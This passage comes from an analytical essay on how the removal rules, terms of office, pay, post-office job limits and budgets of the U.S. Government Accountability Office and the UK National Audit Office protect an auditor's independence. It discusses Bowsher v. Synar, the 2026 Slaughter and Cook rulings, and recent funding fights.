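The fourth premise was the easiest to defend. The Comptroller General's task required judgment, though the Act's supporters claimed it was mechanical. He had to forecast the economy, interpret the Act and settle disagreements between two sets of forecasters, and the President had to obey the result.

#### Is removal too difficult to matter?

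In his dissent, Justice Byron White accepted that Congress could not execute the law through its own agents and that the Comptroller General's new powers were executive. He disputed that the removal clause made the Comptroller General obedient to Congress.

White concluded that the removal clause made the Comptroller General "one of the most independent officers in the entire federal establishment", and he had a good deal of evidence. Congress could remove the Comptroller General only on listed grounds and after a hearing, and White thought a court could presumably review the removal. Unless the President agreed, Congress would need a "feat of bipartisanship" greater than impeachment requires. Congress also had far better ways to put pressure on him. Without any finding of misconduct, it could reduce his salary, staff or budget, take away his duties or abolish his post. White cited two scholars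 of GAO, writing forty years apart, who both judged the Comptroller General practically immune from dismissal. The earlier one, Harvey Mansfield, wanted the President to control many of GAO's functions, so he had no motive to exaggerate its independence.

The majority gave three answers. First, the separation of powers cannot depend on whether an official is on good terms with Congress, because structural protections have to last through years when relations are bad. Second, an unused power still counts. Impeachment, for example, keeps its force even though Congress seldom uses it. Third, Congress had always regarded the auditor as its own officer, and Comptrollers General had seen themselves the same way.

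The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Burger quoted a congressman who had boasted in 1921 that the removal provisions would give Congress "absolute control of the man's destiny in office". White checked the dates and found that the bill then still provided for removal by concurrent resolution, with no part for the President, so the congressman was describing a rule that never became law.

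White has the better account of how Comptrollers General behave. If fear of dismissal shaped their conduct, one would expect Congress to have threatened to dismiss one at least once in sixty-five years. The majority's strongest point is about institutional design. A good record under past Congresses cannot guarantee the conduct of a future one, and White never fully answers this. But Burger did not explain why an official would fear a two-thirds vote that has never happened more than a budget cut that Congress could make next year.

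An auditor whom Congress can dismiss will be a poor judge of Congress if Burger's second premise is right. But if dismissal is too remote to influence anyone, as White argued, the removal clause doesn't explain much about whom the auditor tries to please.

#### A different reason for the same result

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Thurgood Marshall, agreed that the Act was unconstitutional but thought the removal clause had little to do with it. He saw no sign that Congress had ever threatened a Comptroller General over policy, and he presumed that Congress would dismiss one only on the grounds in the statute.

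Stevens focused on whom the Comptroller General works for. Of the five investigative duties in GAO's statute, four expressly involve serving Congress. GAO must investigate when a chamber or certain committees order it to, and it may lend staff to a committee for up to a year. Stevens concluded that the Comptroller General is an agent of Congress, much like the head of the Congressional Budget Office. To make policy that binds the country, Congress must pass a bill through both chambers and present it to the President. It cannot avoid this by having an agent make the policy.

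White found this puzzling, because many officials, including the President, must report to Congress, and nobody thinks that makes them agents of Congress. The objection has some force, but GAO's ties to Congress go well beyond an ordinary duty to report. If Stevens was right, repealing the removal clause would not change the result, because an auditor who works mainly for the legislature could not give binding orders of this importance, however secure the auditor's job.

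#### Which law should give way?

The majority had found a conflict between the statute that let Congress remove the Comptroller General and the one that let the Comptroller General decide spending cuts. Striking down either statute would have resolved the conflict.

Justice Harry Blackmun thought the Court had struck down the wrong provision. Both chambers of Congress had told the Court that, if one provision had to go, they would rather lose their power to remove the auditor. Blackmun saw no sense in disabling a major budget law to save a 65-year-old power that nobody had used and most people had forgotten. He also thought the result was arbitrary. Under the lower court's reasoning, he wrote, the removal clause would presumably have been struck down instead if the Comptroller General had sued fifteen minutes before Synar did.

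Burger replied that deleting the clause might make the Comptroller General "subservient to the Executive Branch" and upset everything else Congress had asked GAO to do. He also noted that the 1985 Act had a fallback under which Congress would vote on the cuts itself. In 1987 Congress revised the law and gave the final calculation to the director of OMB, the President's budget office, although it had wanted to keep that power away from the President.

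The Court did not rule on GAO's other powers, though its reasoning makes some of them look doubtful. Burger listed several, including authority to impose certain civil penalties, to consider complaints about government contracts and to sue for the release of withheld funds. Blackmun observed that the majority's test would also seem to cover much older duties, such as settling claims against the government and deciding conclusively whether a payment is legal. White concluded that, on the majority's theory, the removal clause had been unconstitutional since 1921. Stevens, however, thought that many of GAO's existing functions might be too minor to raise the problem.

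British law has never had to deny executive powers to an auditor whom the legislature can remove. Under the 1866 Act, the two Houses could remove the auditor even though he also controlled the release of public money. Burger contrasted the American system with Britain's, where the executive answers to the legislature and ministers sit in it.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

After *Bowsher*, Congress still seemed able to create an auditor with executive power. It could give up its own part in dismissals and let the President remove the auditor only for cause, meaning on grounds listed in law. White stressed that the majority had not held that the President must be free to dismiss every official with executive power at will. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Court had upheld a law that let the President dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices,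 only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Dozens of agencies came to have similar protection.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended protection from dismissal without cause for FTC commissioners, and probably for the heads of most similar agencies. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not allege inefficiency or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026.

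Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the Constitution's statement that the executive power belongs to "a President". One person cannot administer every law alone, so others must help. Roberts argued that if those helpers could use the President's power against the President's wishes, voters would no longer know whom to hold responsible, so the President must be able to dismiss them at will. He also cited the First Congress's conclusion in 1789 that the President already had the power to remove department heads. He overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

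The ruling depends on what counts as executive power, which the Court did not fully define. It did point to the FTC's powers to make rules that bind companies, judge cases against them and sue in the name of the United States. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy, identifies a further test in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026): an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties".

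Roberts also used *Bowsher* as a precedent. He described the FTC's work as "the very essence of 'execution' of the law", the phrase Burger had applied to the Comptroller General's budget report. Slaughter's opponents saw an official whom the President cannot dismiss as unaccountable, and the Court suggested that such officials often end up taking direction from Congress. The same worry led Burger to limit the Comptroller General's powers.

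Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that the framers did not debate the question at their convention. She wrote that early politicians and judges disagreed about it, and that Congress had relied on independent commissions since 1887. She also predicted "chaos" as judges worked out which other officials had lost their protection. The historical dispute will probably continue, but anyone designing an American institution now has to follow the majority's rule.

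### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, which concerned a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the President can remove them only for cause. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. A lower court ordered that she stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, but the Court refused by five votes to four.

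Accounts differ on how much the case settled. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Court upheld the governors' protection as constitutional because of the Federal Reserve's distinct historical tradition. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, which better fits its procedural position. The Court found the government unlikely to win because the statute required it to give Cook a chance to answer the allegation before dismissing her. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, added that the decision did not settle whether Trump could eventually remove Cook for cause.

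*Cook* gives only limited support for protecting an auditor. The exception rests on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, and an audit agency with power to give orders would need a historical tradition of its own. The case is more useful on procedure. Roberts wrote that the government's position would in effect turn for-cause protection into "at-will employment". If a President could dismiss an official immediately after making an accusation, the list of permitted grounds would offer little protection. The Comptroller General's statute is clearer on this point than the Federal Reserve's because it expressly requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

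### What Congress can still create

Under *Bowsher*, an official whom Congress can dismiss may not execute the law, and under *Slaughter*, the President must generally be able to dismiss at will an official who does execute it. An auditor whom neither Congress nor the President can easily dismiss therefore has to do without executive power.

| Who can dismiss the official | Audit and report | Give binding orders |
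|---|---|---|
| Congress, by joint resolution | Allowed | Not allowed, under *Bowsher* |
| The President, only for cause | Probably allowed | Generally not allowed, under *Slaughter*; the Federal Reserve is an exception |
| The President, at will | Allowed | Allowed |

The middle row shows why Blackmun's solution would no longer work. In 1986 the Court could have struck out the removal clause and let the Comptroller General keep the power to decide spending cuts, with nobody able to dismiss him without good reason. After *Slaughter*, an official with that power would probably serve at the President's pleasure. Burger feared that deleting the clause would put the auditor under the executive. Blackmun thought this was overdone, but forty years later it is a fairly accurate description of the law.

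An auditor who only investigates and reports has a stronger claim to protection from dismissal. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that some offices carry no executive power, and it did not reject the idea that officials in such offices may have protection from the President. Examining an agency's records and reporting their contents to Congress looks like helping the legislature inform itself. Nobody has to obey a GAO report, which is frustrating when an agency ignores good advice, but is also the best legal argument for preventing the President from dismissing the auditor who wrote it.

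The same reasoning suggests that giving an auditor more powers could make the auditor easier to dismiss. If Congress let the Comptroller General fine agencies or order private companies, including AGI developers, to change their practices, the President could argue that the office had become executive and that its protection against dismissal was void. GAO already has a few powers that could be used to support this argument, such as its power to sue.

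Congress has other ways to limit a President's influence over an agency that gives orders. The Congressional Research Service mentions a quorum, which would stop an agency from acting with too few members, and a supermajority rule, which would require at least one vote from the minority party. Either might slow a partisan takeover. But the President can now dismiss the minority members of most such agencies, as Trump did at the FTC, and a commission without them would be unable to act. That may suit an audited body that wants fewer investigations.

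### Dismissals at the Library of Congress

The rule that a President cannot dismiss a legislative official applies only if the official counts as legislative, and Trump has tested this at the Library of Congress. The Library is formally part of the legislative branch. The President nominates its head, the Librarian, and the Senate confirms the nominee, as with the Comptroller General. In *Bowsher*, Stevens named the Librarian as an obvious example of a congressional agent appointed by the President.

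In May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and replaced her with Todd Blanche, then the second most senior official in the Justice Department. The administration then tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library. Perlmutter sued, arguing that Blanche had not been validly appointed as acting Librarian and so could not remove her (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026).

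Perlmutter's case resembles what an auditor might face. The Register's duties include advising Congress. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* describes the dismissal as apparent punishment for her report on the use of copyrighted works to train generative AI. The centre is an advocacy group that supports her in court, so its account of the motive should be read with some caution. It also filed a brief for two senior House Democrats, who argue that Congress created the Register as a legislative officer under the Librarian. If they are right, only a lawful Librarian may dismiss her, and the President may not do so directly.

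In September 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed Perlmutter to stay in office while her case continued. The administration asked the Supreme Court to undo that order. The justices waited until they had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*, then refused the request on 30 June 2026. CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026) calls this a rare loss for the administration in its efforts to dismiss officials. But the justices noted in their two-sentence order that it was "not a ruling on the merits of the legal issues".

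The case then returned to the appeals court, which in September was still considering whether the President can remove the Register. The administration has argued there that Cook's victory does not entitle Perlmutter to keep her job during the appeal, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. No court has finally decided whether a President may dismiss officials at the Library.

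A Comptroller General would have a stronger case against dismissal by the President than the Librarian of Congress or the head of the Copyright Office. The Librarian's statute sets a ten-year term but has no clause on removal, so a President can argue that the ordinary power to dismiss one's own appointees applies. The Comptroller General's statute provides two routes for removal, and the President can't use either alone. The Copyright Office also registers claims and makes rules that affect private parties, so it is easier to describe as executive than the Comptroller General's office, which mostly writes reports.

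The replacement of Hayden is the more troubling precedent for GAO. GAO's vacancy rules should prevent a President from installing an outsider, but a President willing to dismiss the head of GAO unlawfully might also ignore those rules, as Perlmutter says happened at the Library. The remedy would be a lawsuit, and Perlmutter waited about four months for the order that let her remain. During a similar wait, a stand-in loyal to the President could hold back any report GAO was about to publish.

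## Why the auditor serves one long term

The heads of GAO and the NAO cannot serve a second term, so they do not have to earn reappointment. This would be true even if the term lasted only three years. Their long terms, fifteen years at GAO and ten at the NAO, also usually keep them in office after the government that appointed them has gone, and give them time to learn a very large job.

### Reappointment, changes of government and experience

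An auditor who hopes for a second term has a reason to go easy on whoever decides it. John Tiner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, reviewed the NAO's governance for the Public Accounts Commission in 2008 and wrote that the prospect of reappointment might compromise an auditor's judgements "as the possible renewal of his term approaches", either in reality or in perception. Perception matters because a mild report in the year before a renewal would look suspicious even if the department deserved it.

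A long term also protects the auditor by outlasting the government. As CREW points out, a President's term lasts four years and nobody can be elected more than twice, so a full fifteen-year term always covers more than one presidency. Dodaro's ran from Barack Obama's first term to Donald Trump's second. This does little for an auditor in the early years, when the President who made the appointment may still be in office, but most of the auditor's work will concern other administrations.

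The British term gives no such guarantee, because no law limits how long a Prime Minister or a party may govern. Margaret Thatcher was Prime Minister for more than eleven years, and her party stayed in power for eighteen. A British auditor could spend all ten years auditing governments run by the party whose leader proposed the appointment, which makes the opposition chair's veto more important.

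A long term is easy to defend on grounds of experience. GAO credits it with a continuity of leadership that is rare in government, and Walker's time there suggests how slowly a large audit office changes. He arrived in November 1998. In GAO's *Interview with David Walker, Comptroller General of the United States, 1998-2008* (2021), he describes producing the office's first strategic plan, released in 2000, and cutting the number of its units from 35 to 13. GAO changed its name from the General Accounting Office in 2004, in his sixth year, after a four-year term would have ended.

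Experience still seems the weakest of the three reasons. Dodaro had run GAO for almost three years before his term began, so he had little need of fifteen more to learn how it worked. Experience is also a reason against the ban on second terms, which forces out an excellent auditor when he or she knows the most.

### A worked example

The effect of a term's length depends on the risk of dismissal. To illustrate, suppose an auditor values each year in office at 1 and is deciding whether to publish a harsh report. The expected loss from publishing is the number of years at stake multiplied by the added chance of losing them.

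If an auditor on a four-year renewable term would otherwise be certain of renewal, and a report halves that chance, the expected loss is 4 × 0.5, or 2.0 years in office. An auditor one year into a single fifteen-year term has no renewal to lose but has 14 years left. If the report adds a 20 per cent risk of dismissal, the expected loss is 14 × 0.2, or 2.8 years, which is worse than under the renewable term. If the added risk is only 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.14 years.

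| Term | Years at stake | Effect of a harsh report | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years, renewable | 4 | Chance of renewal falls by half | 2.0 |
| Fifteen years, one served | 14 | Dismissal risk rises by 20% | 2.8 |
| Fifteen years, one served | 14 | Dismissal risk rises by 1% | 0.14 |
| Ten years, one served | 9 | Dismissal risk rises by 20% | 1.8 |
| Ten years, one served | 9 | Dismissal risk rises by 1% | 0.09 |

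A long term protects the auditor only where dismissal is hard, because it also gives the auditor more to lose. For an auditor with 14 years left, the fifteen-year term becomes worse than the renewable one once the added risk of dismissal passes about 14 per cent. A country that copied GAO's fifteen-year term but let the President dismiss the auditor at will could make its auditor more timid.

Under a single term, the pressure also falls over time, because the auditor has less time in office left to lose. In the last year, a 20 per cent risk of dismissal is an expected loss of at most 0.2 years. Under a renewable term, the pressure probably grows towards the end, because the people deciding on renewal will remember the latest report best.

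For GAO, 1 per cent looks closer to the truth than 20, since Congress has never removed a Comptroller General. Some anecdotes fit this. In Nextgov's *Man on a mission* (2007), the consultant Mark Abramson said Walker was willing to practise what he preached partly because his fifteen-year tenure gave him political cover. In the GAO interview, Walker recalls that a Speaker of the House asked GAO to study whether a law had harmed men's college sports, but not whether it had helped women's. Walker replied that GAO would have to study both or violate its own values, and the Speaker gave way. An admirer's opinion and Walker's own recollection are not strong evidence, but the second story suggests that secure tenure can help an auditor resist the legislature as well as the executive.

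The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation and the humiliation of dismissal. More seriously, it leaves out what happens after the auditor leaves office. Suppose the government could offer a departing auditor a job worth as much as four years in office, and a harsh report halved the chance of getting it. The expected loss from a harsh report would again be 2.0, the same as under the renewable term. A ban on reappointment therefore achieves little if the audited body can reward the auditor in some other way.

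### Pay

The UK's 2011 Act guards against rewards during the auditor's term by requiring the Prime Minister and the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts to agree on the auditor's pay before the appointment. The agreement can include a formula for later increases, but no part of the pay may depend on performance. If the auditor could earn a bonus, someone would have to judge their performance each year, and that person might count a year without conflict with ministers as a good one. As under the 1866 Act, the salary comes straight from the government's general fund.

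Agreeing on the amount was harder. The auditor used to earn the same as a High Court judge, which Tiner thought was the wrong comparison for a post that needed to attract people who could run a large organisation. In the Public Accounts Commission's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifteenth Report*, MPs agreed with him and suggested matching the pay of the Treasury's most senior official, with an adjustment for the bonuses that official could earn. The NAO objected in a memorandum to the Public Accounts Commission that officials of that rank had individually set salaries, so the auditor's pay might have changed whenever the Treasury got a new head. The Act does not tie the auditor's pay to that of any other post.

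The U.S. Code sets the Comptroller General's salary at level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior federal officials. The President cannot raise or cut it, and there is no bonus to withhold. Congress could still reduce the salary by passing a law, whereas the Constitution forbids it to reduce a sitting federal judge's pay.

Retirement rules can also shorten a term. Until 1988 a Comptroller General had to retire at 70, so nobody appointed after 55 could serve the full fifteen years. The law now permits retirement after 70 for someone with ten years' service, but does not require it. This lets an older auditor finish the term and widens the choice of candidates. A Comptroller General who takes office at 65 may now also stay until 80, unless Congress finds a permanent disability.

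### Jobs after the audit office

The British restrictions on later jobs result from the fixed term. An auditor with no end date could expect to retire from the post, but one who leaves after ten years may well want another job. The Public Accounts Commission thought it essential that nobody could see such a job as a reward for lenient audits. It proposed a lifetime ban on working for any body that the NAO had audited and on taking any post that the government fills.

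The 2011 Act shortened the ban to two years. During that time a former Comptroller and Auditor General may not hold a post that the Crown fills, work for a body the NAO audits, or provide services to either. The only exceptions are the equivalent audit posts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The two-year wait makes it risky to rely on a minister's private hint of a job, because the minister may have lost office before the auditor can take it. But an auditor in his or her fifties could wait that long. A lifetime ban would have been safer, although it might have discouraged younger candidates from applying.

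The Act is weaker on private companies that sell to the government. The commission worried about defence contractors in particular, and wanted former auditors to seek advice before taking any job and to follow that advice. The Act requires them to consult an adviser only about the kinds of post that the commission specifies, and the section does not require them to follow the advice.

The American statute creating the Comptroller General's post has no comparable restriction and leaves the matter to general ethics law. Walker's departure shows how easily a long term can end early. He resigned after nine years and four months to run a new foundation, to which the financier Peter Peterson had committed at least $1 billion, according to GAO's *David M. Walker, U.S. Comptroller General, Announces Early Departure* (2008). Walker later said he had intended to serve all fifteen years. He left because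 a Comptroller General could describe the country's budget problems but could not campaign for solutions.

Nothing suggests that Walker got the job as a reward for going easy on anyone, since he had spent years warning both parties about the deficit. But his case shows that the law makes it hard for others to end the auditor's term while letting the auditor leave for a better offer at any time. An AGI developer could afford to pay a former auditor far more than most governments can, so a strict rule on its auditor's later jobs might be needed even more than a long term.

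### Why Britain gave up open-ended tenure

Under the UK Parliament's 1866 Act, the auditor held office "during good behaviour", with no end date. This arguably protected the auditor's independence better than the ten-year term that replaced it, because the auditor did not have to seek reappointment or think about a next employer.

Parliament changed the rule because it was worried about how the office was run. The commission ordered Tiner's review in July 2007, amid controversy over the expenses of John Bourn, who had been Comptroller and Auditor General since 1988. Tiner thought an office could become too closely associated with one person's character, and that organisations improve with occasional new leadership. He also wanted a term long enough for a new auditor to settle in and lead effectively.

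Tiner proposed eight years. He said other countries' single terms ranged from five years in Norway to fifteen in the United States, and he wanted Britain towards the shorter end, but he thought five years was too short for such a complex job. The Public Accounts Commission had stressed that an auditor needs time to become established and gain experience, and it preferred "a slightly longer term, of ten years". That reasoning would support nine or twelve years equally well, and ten seems to have been a compromise between two sensible aims rather than a calculation. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* record that the government accepted the ten-year term.

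A fixed term has another advantage, which the review did not discuss. An auditor with open-ended tenure can choose when to retire and so influence which Prime Minister proposes the successor. A known end date makes this harder, although an auditor can still resign early. It also lets politicians start the search for a successor in good time.

### When the appointment is a mistake

A long term also keeps a partisan or incompetent auditor in place. If the Senate confirms Eric Ueland before the end of 2026, he could serve until late 2041, spending about two years auditing the President who nominated him and almost thirteen auditing that President's successors.

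Opponents of the nomination have stressed the length of the term. Krawzak quotes Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal spending, who said it would be "lunacy" to give Ueland a fifteen-year term. *Russell Vought’s Plan to Wreck the GAO for the Next 15 Years* (Noah, 2026) makes the same objection and describes Ueland as Vought's protégé. Murray and Noah are openly hostile to the administration, but their point about the length of the term would apply to any President's bad choice.

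Some of Ueland's conflicts of interest would fade within a few years, because most audits of decisions made in 2025 and 2026 should be finished by then. For example, he oversaw the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, which GAO is investigating, according to Marketplace's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026). Loyalty to a party could last much longer, and might make a Comptroller General too gentle with one party's Presidents and unfairly harsh with the other's.

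American law makes it easier to remove an incompetent auditor than a biased one. The grounds for removal include inefficiency and neglect of duty, but not partisanship. Congress would have little basis for removing an auditor who worked hard and met every deadline but always played down one party's failures, unless the bias amounted to malfeasance. Britain's Parliament could remove a biased auditor more easily because it needs no grounds, but that makes an honest auditor equally easy to remove. Adding "bias" to the American list would not help much, because the people deciding whether an auditor was partisan would be partisans themselves.

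GAO's record since 1980 shows that a long term works well for people whom both parties accept, but it provides almost no evidence of how the term would work for someone whom one party strongly opposed. Walker told Marketplace that the Senate had unanimously confirmed the last three Comptrollers General, including him. By contrast, the Senate confirmed Ueland to his present job by 52 votes to 45, along party lines.

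GAO's staff and outside reviewers would limit the damage a new head could do. Most of the staff would have arrived before the head, and the reviewers check the quality of the office's work. The head would find it difficult to distort a financial audit without somebody noticing, but would have more room to distort performance audits, the choice of what to examine, and legal decisions on withheld spending.

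Having a single head makes the problem worse. In Roll Call's *Q&A With Former Comptrollers General Charles Bowsher and David Walker* (2009), Bowsher contrasted GAO with the Federal Reserve's board and the Supreme Court, where several people hold long appointments together. He thought a single head made GAO more agile and responsive to Congress. He may be right, but a bad Comptroller General, unlike a bad Fed governor or justice, has no colleagues who can outvote them.

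A long term reduces political pressure on the auditor in office, but it also increases political pressure on the appointment, because the appointment becomes more valuable to whoever controls it. When the Foundation for American Innovation urged Republican senators to prioritise the search, it cited the post's "outsized influence on American governance over the next 15 years".

### Ten years or fifteen

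In a 2025 opinion article in The Hill, *Choosing the next comptroller general is too important*, Walker suggested that Congress consider cutting the term from fifteen years to ten and taking the President out of the appointment. He gave no reason for choosing ten. In 2009 he had praised the post for letting its holder take a longer and broader view of the country's problems, although he served less than ten years himself.

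There is a good case for a ten-year term instead of fifteen, even without Walker's reasons. It would shorten a bad appointment by a third, so Ueland would leave in 2036. It would still exceed the eight years a President can serve by winning two elections. It would reduce independence only slightly, because an auditor whose harsh report adds a 1 per cent risk of dismissal early in the term can expect to lose almost nothing under either length. If dismissal ever became easy, the auditor with the shorter term would have less to lose.

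A fifteen-year term means fewer vacancies than a ten-year term and leaves the auditor with less of a later career for anyone to influence. If each vacancy lasted two years, acting heads would run GAO for about 12 per cent of the time under fifteen-year terms and 17 per cent under ten-year terms. Someone appointed at 50 would leave at 65 rather than 60. Bowsher, who served all fifteen years, told Roll Call that the term "works well", but this is weaker evidence because a former holder of the post might be expected to say so, and he was speaking long before the dispute over Ueland.

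Shorter terms would also let more Presidents choose an auditor. If every auditor served a full term and vacancies were brief, a President in office for eight years would have about a 53 per cent chance of filling the post under fifteen-year terms, and an 80 per cent chance under ten-year terms. This would spread the choice more evenly between the parties and give Congress more practice at the search, but more Presidents would be audited by someone they had chosen.

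R Street would rather change who makes the appointment, which would address the cause of the 2026 trouble more directly. A ten-year term would reduce the harm a bad appointee could do, but not the chance of appointing one. The two reforms are compatible, though, and ten years looks slightly better than the present term as long as a President can nominate someone the opposition has not accepted. Congress would need to add a British-style limit on later jobs, since more auditors would leave with years of work ahead of them. It should also apply any shorter term only to future appointees, because cutting a sitting auditor's term would dismiss them without the hearing or the grounds that present law requires.

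## Who controls the office's money, work programme and conduct

Protection from dismissal covers the head of an audit office, but not the budget that pays for its staff. As Justice White noted in *Bowsher*, Congress can put pressure on GAO by cutting its budget. The House of Representatives worked on bills to cut GAO's funding by nearly half in 2025 and by a quarter in 2026. Neither cut had become law by early December 2026. The NAO has had less trouble over funding, although its money also depends on an annual vote in the legislature.

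### GAO's appropriation

Most of GAO's money comes from a spending bill that Congress passes each year for the legislative branch. The President cannot alter GAO's request, because federal law requires the President's budget to include the legislative branch's requests "without change", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). Executive agencies, however, need OMB to approve their requests. The President can still veto the bill, and the President's allies in Congress can propose cuts that the White House cannot make itself.

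In June 2025 a House subcommittee approved $415.4 million for GAO in fiscal year 2026, down from $811.9 million the year before. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) quotes David Valadao, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, as saying that Congress should "lead by example" in reducing spending. It also quotes an opponent of the bill, who thought the "only plausible explanation" for the cut was anger at GAO for finding that the White House had withheld money unlawfully. Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025) reports that Senate appropriators voted the next month to keep GAO's funding unchanged. Congress enacted the Senate's figure on 12 November 2025, six weeks into the fiscal year.

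The House Appropriations Committee tried again in May 2026 with a smaller cut.

| Fiscal year | GAO's request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | More than $915 million | $415.4 million | $811.9 million | $811.9 million |
| 2027 | $860.1 million | $611.9 million | $860 million (draft) | Nothing final by 5 December 2026 |

The savings argument fits the 2027 bill badly. The committee gave the Congressional Budget Office its full request and raised funding for the Library of Congress by 2.7% and for the Capitol Police by 6.5%. GAO would have lost exactly $200 million, while the bill's total reduction was only $93.2 million, so the other bodies would have gained about $107 million overall. The committee also barred GAO from using its money to sue the executive over withheld funds unless both chambers agreed first. Members voted 33 to 27 against giving GAO more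 money and 34 to 28 against removing the bar on lawsuits. Some of them may simply think GAO is too big, but such a narrowly aimed cut, with that condition attached, looks more like retaliation than an attempt to save money.

The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch* warns that the House bill would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. The summary is partisan, but GAO's own figures support that estimate. In testimony to a House subcommittee in March, Brown (2026) budgeted $742.7 million for 3,190 staff outside the inspector general's office, or about $233,000 each. The bill would have left GAO $248 million short of its request. If the whole shortfall had come from staffing, GAO would have lost about 1,070 posts, a third of its planned workforce.

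In November the Senate again sided with GAO. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) describes a draft from Senate Republicans that provided $860 million and left out the bar on lawsuits. A stopgap law funded the government only until 11 December, so the two chambers had little time to agree on a final figure.

Congress has enacted none of these cuts, but GAO has still shrunk because Congress has frozen its appropriation since fiscal year 2024 while costs have risen. Even if Congress grants the full request for 2027, staffing will be 10.2% below its level at the end of fiscal year 2024. A freeze attracts far less attention than a proposal to halve the budget, but over enough years it could have a similar effect.

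### The NAO's estimate

The Treasury sets most British departments' budgets through its spending reviews, but not the NAO's. Under the 2011 Act, the NAO and the Comptroller and Auditor General jointly prepare an estimate of what the office needs. The Public Accounts Commission reviews the estimate, makes any changes it thinks appropriate and lays it before the House of Commons, which then votes the money. The commission must consider advice from the Committee of Public Accounts or the Treasury, but it doesn't have to follow it.

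The latest budget round went smoothly. The National Audit Office proposed its 2026-27 budget in February 2026, and the Committee of Public Accounts questioned the auditor about it on 12 February. The same day, the committee's chair, Clifton-Brown (2026), told the commission in *National Audit Office proposed Main Estimate 2026–27* that the plans were "appropriate". The Treasury sent its own advice in a letter on 4 March, which the commission later published as *Letter from the Treasury Officer of Accounts* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Main Estimate 2026-27* (2026), which reached the Commons in April, asked for the same amount as the February proposal.

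The NAO had made the request easy to accept. It expected its audit costs to rise by £5.2 million, but planned to cover £4.5 million of that from extra income, mostly audit fees and some rent from spare floors of its London building. That left Parliament to provide £0.7 million. The NAO could hardly have asked for much more, because its work includes telling departments to economise.

The auditor's pay comes straight from the government's general fund and does not depend on the annual vote. Neither does the salary of the NAO's chair. The two salaries cost £350,000, about 0.3% of the office's net spending. The general fund would also pay any damages if somebody successfully sued the auditor or the NAO for a breach of duty in an audit, so a wealthy contractor could not bankrupt the auditor with a lawsuit. A hostile majority in the Commons could still reduce the other 99.7% of the budget.

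In law, the NAO's budget is probably easier to cut than GAO's. The Senate has been GAO's main defence in both of the last two years, whereas the House of Lords has no real say over public spending. The NAO relies on the commission and on an expectation that ministers will not use their majority against it. Ministers have had less reason to try, because the NAO has no equivalent of GAO's role in ruling on whether a President has unlawfully withheld funds.

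### The DOGE request

On 13 May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump had created to cut federal spending and staff, emailed GAO to discuss assigning a team there. It cited the executive order that had established DOGE.

Three days later, GAO refused to let the President's staff into the building. Its general counsel, Emmanuelli Perez (2025), replied in *Message regarding Government Accountability Office and Department of Government Efficiency* that GAO belongs to the legislative branch and that executive orders do not apply to it. She cited *Bowsher*, a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court had used GAO's place in the legislative branch to deny the Comptroller General power over spending cuts.

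GAO's leaders also told their staff and members of Congress that they had refused to let DOGE assign a team to the office, according to MPR News' *DOGE tried assigning a team to the Government Accountability Office. It refused* (2025). That was sensible, because DOGE could have ignored a letter of refusal, and Congress would then have known that it was persisting.

A DOGE team with access to GAO's systems might have seen unfinished audits of the agencies that DOGE was reorganising, and perhaps the names of officials who had helped the auditors. About five weeks after DOGE's request, the House subcommittee approved its plan to halve GAO's budget to $415.4 million. There is no evidence that the plan was connected to the request. GAO had legal grounds to refuse DOGE, but it would have had none to contest the lower appropriation if Congress had enacted it.

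### Who chooses what to audit

GAO may begin audits on its own initiative, but it spends nearly all its resources on requests and mandates from Congress. A mandate is an instruction written into a law or an accompanying report, while a request usually comes from a committee. According to GAO (2025), Congress directs what the office works on, but not how it does the work or what it finds.

The choice of question can influence the answer. The Speaker who wanted Walker to study only men's college sports did not interfere with GAO's methods, but the report would still have been lopsided. Walker could resist because he had the standing to argue with a Speaker. A more junior manager might find it harder to resist a committee's staff.

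A great merit of American practice is that the President's opponents can also request audits. GAO routinely works for the chair or the senior minority member of more than 90% of Congress's standing committees. Brookings examined a set of GAO's decisions on whether agencies had obeyed spending law. Almost half came from congressional requests, most of them made by members of the opposition party. A majority that wants to protect its President can't easily stop GAO from auditing a subject as long as the minority keeps asking.

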